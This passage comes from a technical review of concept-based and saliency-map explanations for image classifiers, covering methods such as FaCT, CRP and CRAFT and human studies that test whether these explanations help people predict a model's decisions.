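output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)
```

where x is the input, w is the unit's weights scaled to length one, and cos(w, x) is the cosine similarity between them. B is a setting that controls how strongly the unit favours inputs that resemble its weights.

Suppose w is (0.6, 0.8), x is (4, 3) and B is 2. Then w · x is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is about 4.6. A weighted sum with weights of 0.576 and 0.768 gives the same output, and each input contributes about 2.3 to it. The weights differ for every picture, but for any one picture each layer is a weighted sum. A chain of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the logit.

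Parchami-Araghi and colleagues inserted the autoencoder at a chosen layer of a trained B-cos network. At each grid position, it rebuilds the activations from a few concepts, usually 16 or 32 out of a set of 8,192 or 16,384. The rest of the network then runs on the rebuilt activations, so whatever the autoencoder misses can't affect the logit. This removes the leftover term that ICE and MCD have. The logit is

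```
logit = Σ_k Σ_cells  weight(cell, k) × amount(cell, k)
```

Adding up the cells for one concept k gives its contribution. The autoencoder's encoder has no constants either, so the earlier layers can divide that contribution among the pixels, giving a table with a row for every pixel. The maps in the paper divide the amount of a concept among the pixels rather than its contribution. In the zebra example, the map for stripes would show 4, 4, 0, 0 instead of 3, 3, 0, 0. The researchers report that the two kinds of map looked much the same.

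FaCT gives the example of a basketball photograph that the model labelled "volleyball". The pixel maps for the two classes didn't show why the model confused them, but the concepts did. Four concepts contributed to both logits: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. CRAFT, which finds separate concepts for each class, gave both classes something like a "floor" concept on the same photograph, but couldn't show that the two were related. Even when a concept's contribution is exact, its name can be vague. The researchers chose "rugby" for the sports shirt and "flexible" for the limbs, each as the best of three suggestions from an automatic labelling tool.

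### Exact sums and removal

The entries of FaCT's table add up exactly, but removing a region or a concept can change the output by a different amount than its entry. If the second input in the example above changes from 3 to 0, the output falls from 4.6 to 1.4, a drop of 3.2, although that input's contribution was only 2.3. The cosine depends on both inputs, so changing one also changes the weight on the other.

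Deletion is therefore a useful separate check. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of their contributions, on eight pictures from each of 50 ImageNet classes. The logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ranked the same concepts by gradients or by CRAFT's importance measure, especially in earlier layers. CRAFT's measure was at a disadvantage because there were so many concepts that they had to run it with 4 sampling designs instead of its usual 32. Even so, it needed more than 32,000 passes through the network for each picture.

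In early layers, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a handful of concepts were active on every picture. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent an average of all activations. FaCT's ranking still did best when the researchers left those concepts in place. But a user learns little about any one picture from a concept that is active on all of them, even if its exact contribution is large.

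Adding the autoencoder lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% in all the networks tested, and it raised the time a DenseNet-121 took to process 50,000 pictures from 104 seconds to between 108 and 112. Both comparisons are with a B-cos network, so they leave out any loss of accuracy or speed from using B-cos layers in place of ordinary ones. The table describes only FaCT's own predictions, so someone with an ordinary ResNet-50 would have to replace it with a different model to get such a table.

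### Do the concepts mean anything?

To test whether a concept responds to the same kind of thing in different pictures, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues propose the C²-score. It uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, to describe the content at every pixel. For each picture I, they average those descriptions over the area that the concept's map marks, which gives a list of numbers e_I. They then compare the pictures in pairs:

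```
consistency of a concept = Σ_(I ≠ J)  s_I × s_J × cos(e_I, e_J)
C²-score = average consistency − consistency of a random concept
```

Here s_I is the share of the concept's total activation that occurs in picture I. If a concept responds to helmets and its maps mark helmets, the descriptions are similar and the score is high. If the maps mark something different in each picture, the score is low even if the concept is consistent. The score tests the concept and its location together, but it doesn't test whether the network relies on either.

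On a ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the channels of the original B-cos network. They were more consistent than CRAFT's concepts, but part of that lead may come from the formula. The random concept's consistency is almost 0 across all of ImageNet and about 0.40 within a single class, because pictures of one class resemble each other. Each CRAFT concept belongs to one class, so even a perfectly consistent one would score only about 0.60, while a perfect FaCT concept could score close to 1. The comparison with the B-cos channels doesn't have this problem, since all classes share those channels.

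In a user study, 38 volunteers rated the interpretability of concepts on a 5-point scale, based on the ten pictures that activated each concept most. They found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than the B-cos channels. Their rankings correlated with the C²-score, above 0.4 for 33 of the 38.

The study compared ratings for the same concepts with and without maps. Among concepts rated 2.5 or lower without maps, adding maps raised the ratings, by about half a point in early layers. Some increase was likely anyway, because concepts chosen for their low ratings from one group tend to get higher ratings from another. But the maps could well explain the largest gains. A concept for "background", for example, gained 3 points. It is hard to recognise from whole pictures because nearly every picture has a background, so seeing where the concept is helps people work out what it is. The ratings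 measure plausibility, though, and the volunteers didn't have to work out anything about the model's decisions.

### Estimating the table for an ordinary network

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), from *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, estimates a similar table without changing the network. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which ConEx also uses. Each unit passes its relevance R_j back to its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

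```
relevance passed from unit j to input i = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j
```

Here z_ij is the contribution of input i to unit j, and z_j is the total. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) describes the step that CRP adds as a filter. At a chosen layer, CRP keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the rest to zero, and propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. This gives a map for that channel alone. Summing the map over a region gives one entry of the table.

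The entries are estimates because dividing relevance in proportion is a convention. Several rules exist for different kinds of layers, and they can produce different tables for the same prediction. CRP also treats each channel as one concept, although its developers acknowledge that a concept may be spread over several channels.

Even an estimated table can help explain a confusing saliency map. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the map was brightest on the head, but the most relevant concept was a dotted texture on the body. Both can be right, because the head may have the most relevance per unit of area while the dots have more in total because they cover a larger area.

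The table can also show positive and negative evidence that cancels out in an ordinary saliency map. In one network, four channels responded to keys and buttons. For the class "remote control", two that detected round buttons had positive relevance, and one that detected computer keys had negative relevance. If a region has 2 points for round buttons and −2 for computer keys, the saliency map shows 0, the same as for a region that had no effect on the prediction.

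CRP's developers compared it with saliency maps in a study with 25 people per method. They trained one network to rely on a black border around the picture and another to ignore it. Participants knew about the border and used the explanations to judge whether it affected the prediction. The table shows how often they were right.

| Explanation | Network used the border | Network ignored the border |
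|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

This supports combining concepts with places, especially because the border has a fixed position that a saliency map could have marked. However, people in the CRP group saw example pictures as well as a map for each concept, so the study can't show whether the examples, the separate maps or the extra information helped. Participants also found CRP's explanations the least clear.

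### When the concept is in the wrong place

Dividing a prediction by concept is misleading if the concepts have the wrong names. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested for this problem in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add a layer of named concepts to an existing network. They used photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 concepts, such as "white throat". Their concept existence metric is the share of a model's most important concepts that the labels mark as present in the picture.

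The most important concept was present in only 49.3% of the test pictures, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For example, the top concept for an American redstart with a black throat was "white throat".

Part of this result may come from how the metric treats absent concepts. Aysel and colleagues measure importance by multiplying a concept's score by its weight for the class. If the score for "white throat" is −1.5 and the weight is −2, the product is +3, so the lack of a white throat counts in favour of the label. That could be a good reason for the prediction, but the metric would count it as an error. Whether or not the reason is good, a user who reads only "white throat" would be misled. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by score alone, the top concept was present 84.3% of the time.

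Their concept location metric tests whether a concept's map marks the right body part. To make the map, they multiply the channels of the last convolutional layer by the concept vector, add them up, and enlarge the result to picture size. They then keep the brightest part of the map and check whether it contains the centre of the body part. The table shows the results for the most important concept and how often a randomly placed region of the same size would contain a given point.

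| Share of the picture kept | Contains the part's centre | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The maps do only slightly better than chance, and always marking the middle of the picture might do as well, since birds are often there. In one example, the map for "grey leg" covered the bird's whole body. Using a single point as the reference is unlikely to explain such low scores, although it is cruder than using exact part outlines, as FunnyBirds does, and a correct map of a wing's edge would miss the wing's centre.

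These models also have an exact table with a row for each grid cell, because the cells of a concept's map add up to the concept's score, up to a constant factor. The sums are correct even when the concept labelled "grey leg" actually represents the whole bird. Aysel and colleagues suggest that concepts are hard to separate because they occur together. Animals with hooves often have four legs and stand on grass, so a vector trained to detect hooves may respond to any of these.

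*ConceptSMILE* (July 2026) tries to locate concepts in a picture by hiding parts of it. It divides the picture into about seven regions, blacks out random sets of them 50 times, and records how much the response to each concept changes. It then fits a surrogate model that predicts the change from which regions were hidden. The study used 40 photographs of retinas and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The responses came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and from a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures.

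On average, the surrogate explained 85% of the variation in MedSAM's responses and 51% for the vision-language model. It can't assign the rest to regions. On one dataset, the vision-language model's response to vessels changed more when more of the relevant area was hidden (correlation 0.71). Yet the regions the surrogate credited matched the true vessels no better than chance (0.51, where guessing gives 0.5), so an explanation can mark the wrong place even when the concept's response depends on the right evidence.

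The study is small, and some of its figures need checking. For two of the four datasets, many of the vision-language model's location scores match figures given elsewhere for the surrogate's fit to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The experiment also has no classifier to explain. It measures how much each region affects a concept's response, but not how much the concept adds to a logit in that region.

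### Concepts without a place

Some concepts, such as symmetry, don't belong to any single region of the image. Suppose a network adds 4 points to the logit for "butterfly" if the two wings match. Covering either wing removes all 4 points. Splitting the points between the wings as 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2 would give the right total, and the deletions give no reason to prefer any of these splits. FaCT would still divide the points among the pixels, as it always does, but a larger share for one wing wouldn't mean that the symmetry was more in that wing.

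Such concepts are common enough to affect a benchmark. Aysel and colleagues left 23 of their 112 bird concepts out of the location test because these describe the bird's overall size, shape or colour rather than a particular body part. A table could give these concepts an extra row for the whole picture, but a saliency map can only assign values to individual pixels.

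## Human studies: which explanation lets people predict the model

Explanations in any format might help people predict what a classifier will do, so researchers have used prediction to compare them. For example, someone who learns that a classifier relies on whether a butterfly's wings match can predict its decision on a new picture, although no heatmap could mark that rule. In these studies, participants see a classifier's decisions together with explanations and then predict what it will do, and researchers count how often they are right. This measures saliency maps and concepts in the same unit, but the results depend on the participants as well as the explanations.

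### The prediction protocol

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel, Cadène and Serre argue that people understand a classifier's rules if they can use them to predict its output. Their test uses classifiers with two possible outputs, such as "husky" and "wolf". It runs in three rounds, and each round has two steps:

- The participant studies five pictures, each with the classifier's prediction and an explanation.
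- The participant predicts the classifier's output for seven new pictures, which come without explanations. The five studied pictures stay available, so the result depends less on memory.

A baseline group does the same with pictures and predictions only. The utility score compares the two groups after K studied pictures:

```
utility(K) = P(prediction matches the classifier, trained with explanations)
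             / P(prediction matches the classifier, trained without them)
```

The overall utility score is, in effect, a group's average accuracy over the three rounds divided by the baseline group's average. If the baseline group averages 60% and a group with explanations averages 75%, the second group's score is 1.25.

The new pictures have no explanations because an explanation can reveal the answer. If a method drew its maps in red for one class and blue for the other, people could name the class without learning anything about how the classifier works.

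A control group saw maps that mark the eye-catching parts of a picture without using the classifier. If explanations helped only by making people look more carefully, these maps would help too.

Utility scores from different scenarios aren't directly comparable, because the highest possible score depends on how often people are right without explanations. If they are right 75% of the time, the maximum is 1.33.

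### Saliency maps in three scenarios

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the responses of 723, about 30 for each combination of scenario and condition. They excluded people who misunderstood the instructions, failed a practice round or missed an easy check question. The practice round tested whether people could use heatmaps, so the results describe people who were already able to use them.

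The scenarios covered three reasons for wanting an explanation:

- **Finding a bias.** A classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Learning a strategy.** A classifier told apart the leaves of two plant families that people can't separate by shape. It seemed to rely on the veins or the edges of the leaves.
- **Understanding mistakes.** A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

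In the husky and fox scenarios, the classifier was wrong on half the pictures, so someone who simply named the animal would score 50%. The table shows the utility of six kinds of map. An asterisk marks a score significantly better than the baseline.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
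| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted the husky classifier's output 82% of the time, compared with 62% for the baseline group and 52% in the captioned-image study. Saliency maps can therefore help people see what a network relies on, although no map helped with the foxes.

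The ranking of methods changed with the scenario. Plain gradient maps were among the least useful for the huskies and among the most useful for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse maps, like those from Grad-CAM, suit large features such as a snowy background, while finer maps suit leaf veins.

They also tested whether automatic faithfulness scores predict usefulness. Deletion scores, insertion scores and a correlation-based score called μFidelity did not. In the two scenarios where maps helped, the least useful maps had some of the best deletion scores. Six methods per scenario are too few to establish that faithfulness makes maps less useful, but the result does show that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee usefulness. ConEx's lead of about one point on deletion is therefore weak evidence that its heatmaps would help people more than other heatmaps.

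### Concept explanations on the same test

When Fel and colleagues introduced CRAFT, they used the protocol to compare concept explanations with these saliency maps. One group saw ACE's concepts, one saw CRAFT's, and a third saw CRAFT's concepts without the heatmaps that locate them in each picture. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
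|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, with heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT had the highest utility of any method on both the huskies (1.53) and the leaves (1.15). Its 12-point lead over Grad-CAM on the huskies is the clearest result in favour of concept explanations in this kind of study.

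However, the full version of CRAFT combines concepts with heatmaps, which it makes by applying Grad-CAM to one concept at a time. Its users therefore saw much of what the Grad-CAM group saw, divided up by concept. The concepts-only version is a better test of concepts against maps. It beat Grad-CAM by only about two points on the huskies and was slightly behind SmoothGrad on the leaves. The large improvement came from showing users both what the features were and where they were.

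ACE did worse than three of the six saliency methods on the huskies and five of them on the leaves. The choice of concept method therefore mattered more than the choice between concepts and saliency maps.

The comparison is also weaker because Fel and colleagues did not randomly assign people to concepts or saliency maps. They recruited new people for the three concept groups, with between 22 and 32 in each, and took the baseline and saliency-map figures from Colin and colleagues. The recruitment rules also differed slightly. Colin and colleagues generally required workers to have completed 10,000 tasks, and Fel and colleagues required 5,000. Such differences could easily explain a two-point lead but are unlikely to explain a 12-point one. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the same three scenarios to test CRAFT's practical usefulness.

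### Why nothing helped with the foxes

On the foxes, all three groups given concept explanations scored below the baseline group and below the group given the least useful saliency map. This counts against Colin and colleagues' suspicion that saliency maps failed there because they show the "where" but not the "what". If that were the reason, concept explanations should have done better than saliency maps.

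The original evidence for this explanation also has an exception. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked, and proposed that maps stop helping people above some level of similarity. For the foxes, the similarity ranged from 0.378 to 0.410, depending on the map. But it was 0.411 for Integrated Gradients on the leaves, and those maps did help people.

The fox result doesn't rule out that people needed to know the "what". CRAFT may have found concepts that describe foxes well but don't separate the two species, or people may have failed to recognise the concepts in new pictures. The classifier's behaviour may also be too complicated to learn from 15 examples. The baseline group got 60% right, so it had learned something from the pictures and predictions alone. The concept groups scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the explanations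 may have distracted them from patterns they would otherwise have noticed.

### Heatmaps and prototypes in HIVE

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps with prototype explanations in 19 studies of 50 people each. (Sunnie Kim, the first author, is not the Been Kim who introduced TCAV.) Prototypes are the closest thing to concepts here, though they have no names. The studies tested two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree compares a picture with one prototype after another along the branches of a decision tree.

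They used two main tasks:

- **Agreement.** People see one prediction with its explanation and say whether they think the prediction is right.
- **Distinction.** People see explanations for four possible classes and pick the class they think is right.

For Grad-CAM and BagNet, people also picked the class they thought the network had predicted. The explanations stayed visible, unlike in Colin and colleagues' protocol. Kim and colleagues used bird species and hid the class names to keep people from relying on what they already knew. The table shows the results for birds. Guessing would give 25% in the last four rows.

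| Measure | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct predictions | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted wrong predictions | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Found the right class, network right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Found the right class, network wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Found the network's class, network right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
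| Found the network's class, network wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that an explanation makes a prediction more believable even if the prediction is wrong. People's ratings of their own understanding fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5, after they learned how well they had done.

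The ranking depends on the task. Grad-CAM was clearly best in the distinction task when the network was right. In the agreement task, though, people shown Grad-CAM accepted correct predictions only 5 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 20 points for people shown ProtoPNet.

These tasks also differ from a test of faithfulness, because an explanation can describe a network accurately without showing whether the network is right. When the network was wrong, people with Grad-CAM identified the right bird about as often as by guessing, but they identified the network's choice 53.6% of the time, so the maps gave them some information about the network.

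BagNet's heatmaps explain its decisions exactly, because their totals decide the class. To predict the network's choice, people only had to pick the heatmap with the most red. They still succeeded only half the time when the network was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps for the top few classes look too similar for people to tell apart. Heatmaps of this kind came first in the original FunnyBirds benchmark.

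HIVE doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation format, because each method except Grad-CAM comes with its own network. People who saw BagNet's heatmaps were judging a different classifier from those who saw ProtoPNet's prototypes. The distinction task also didn't test the prototype methods on wrong predictions.

### Simplifying explanations for a study

Prototype explanations can be long. ProtoPNet explains one bird with ten prototypes, along with their source pictures, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. Kim and colleagues showed people mainly the matches between prototypes and regions of the picture. ProtoTree can take ten steps to reach a decision, so they showed the network's choice at every step except the last two and asked people to make those two choices themselves.

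Colin and colleagues object that such changes make the comparison unfair, since complexity is part of what makes an explanation hard to use. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects instead that hiding the similarity scores and dividing the prototypes by class gives people a procedure unlike the network's. Kim and colleagues reply, in effect, that their pilot participants couldn't manage the full versions and that they tried to present each method favourably.

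Testing the full explanation makes sense if users will see all of it, and testing a shortened version makes sense if the product would also shorten it. But a poor score for the shortened version doesn't show that the full explanation lacked the information people needed to predict the model.

Part of the difficulty with prototypes was that people and the networks judged similarity differently. People's ratings of how similar a prototype and a region looked correlated at only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores and had no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. If people don't see the resemblance that a network computes, they can't follow its reasoning, even with a perfect interface.

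### How many concepts can people use?

Named concepts avoid the problem of judging similarity, but people still have to recognise the concepts in a picture. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people, building on HIVE's design. Each participant saw ten pictures of scenes and ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present. The screen showed four classes, each explained by a weighted sum of the concepts, and updated the totals as people ticked. Another group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

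One of their explanations shows how overlooking a concept can change a person's prediction. For the class "bedroom", it adds 4.2 points for a bed and subtracts 1.5 for a coffee table and 1.3 for a sofa. With all three in the picture, the total is 1.4. If someone overlooks the coffee table, they get 2.9 instead, which may put "bedroom" ahead of the class the network chose.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's class predicted | Median time per picture |
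|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

As the list of concepts grew, people spent more time on it and recognised a smaller share of the concepts. Prediction accuracy stayed almost the same, perhaps because many of the extra concepts had small weights.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the explanation gave the network's class if every concept was ticked correctly. Perfect recognition would therefore have given 100%, so people's errors in recognizing concepts lowered the result by about 36 points, to 64%.

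The comparison with example pictures is less informative. The researchers worked out the concept groups' predictions from the boxes people ticked, while people in the example group chose a class themselves. Individual accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 points in the group given 8 concepts and 30 in the group given example pictures. With about 31 people per group, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, more than the 4.8-point gap. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offered little or no advantage over examples. No group saw saliency maps, so the study didn't test whether people predict better with concepts than with maps.

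When Ramaswamy and colleagues let people choose between simple explanations and longer ones that matched the network more often, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. They recommend using no more than 32 concepts, whereas a concept bottleneck model for birds may use 112. Even below that limit, people were worse at recognizing concepts when an explanation had 16 than when it had 8.

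Concepts that a method discovers by itself have no names, so people must also work out what each one represents. Fel and colleagues tested this by asking people to find the odd one out among five crops from pictures of one class, four from the same CRAFT concept and one from another. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and the 37 other participants 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The concepts were clearly coherent, but people still often picked the wrong crop.

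### Scoring the explanation and the reader together

A prediction score combines how well an explanation describes a classifier with how well people understand it. Suppose one explanation conveys a rule that predicts the classifier 95% of the time, but only half of the readers grasp it and the rest guess between two classes. Their average accuracy is

```
0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725
```

A cruder explanation conveys a rule that is right only 80% of the time, but everyone understands it, so the average is 0.80. It ranks higher than the first explanation even though it is less faithful. This ranking is right for someone choosing a tool for those readers, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which explanation is more accurate.

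An explanation that convinces people of a false rule will usually score lower in Colin and colleagues' protocol, because predictions based on that rule tend to fail. The agreement task in HIVE doesn't penalize such an explanation if one looks only at how often people accept correct predictions. The study that asked people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier didn't measure prediction.

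People can predict a model accurately from an explanation that isn't faithful. Suppose a classifier labels every snowy picture "wolf" and every other picture "husky", but an explanation attributes the "wolf" label to fir trees. If the trees appear in 90% of the snowy pictures and 10% of the others, people who believe the explanation will predict the classifier correctly 90% of the time. The mistake would show up in pictures with snow but no trees, so a test of faithfulness needs pictures that contain one feature without the other.

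The type of question also matters. The husky classifier relied on the background, which a map can mark, so that scenario suited maps better than a question about fur colour and texture would have. A small set of scenarios can therefore unintentionally favour one format. However, concept explanations do not necessarily do better on "what" questions. Colin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sixt and others that asked people to identify the features that biased a classifier's predictions on artificial pictures. Neither concept explanations nor counterfactual ones, which show how a picture would have to change to get another label, helped more than no explanation.

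Researchers could separate some of these effects by using simulated readers, like GPT-5 in the letter-tag experiment. They could repeat a study with many layouts to see how much the result depends on the display, but a layout that suits a language model may not suit people.

For the foxes, a much simpler program could fit a rule to the concept amounts in the 15 studied pictures and then predict the classifier's output for the new ones. If the program succeeded where people had failed, the concepts contained enough information and the people had missed it. If it failed too, the concepts or the 15 examples were probably inadequate. The same test on saliency maps would require turning each heatmap into a few numbers, such as its brightness on the ears and the tail, and the choice of numbers would affect the score.
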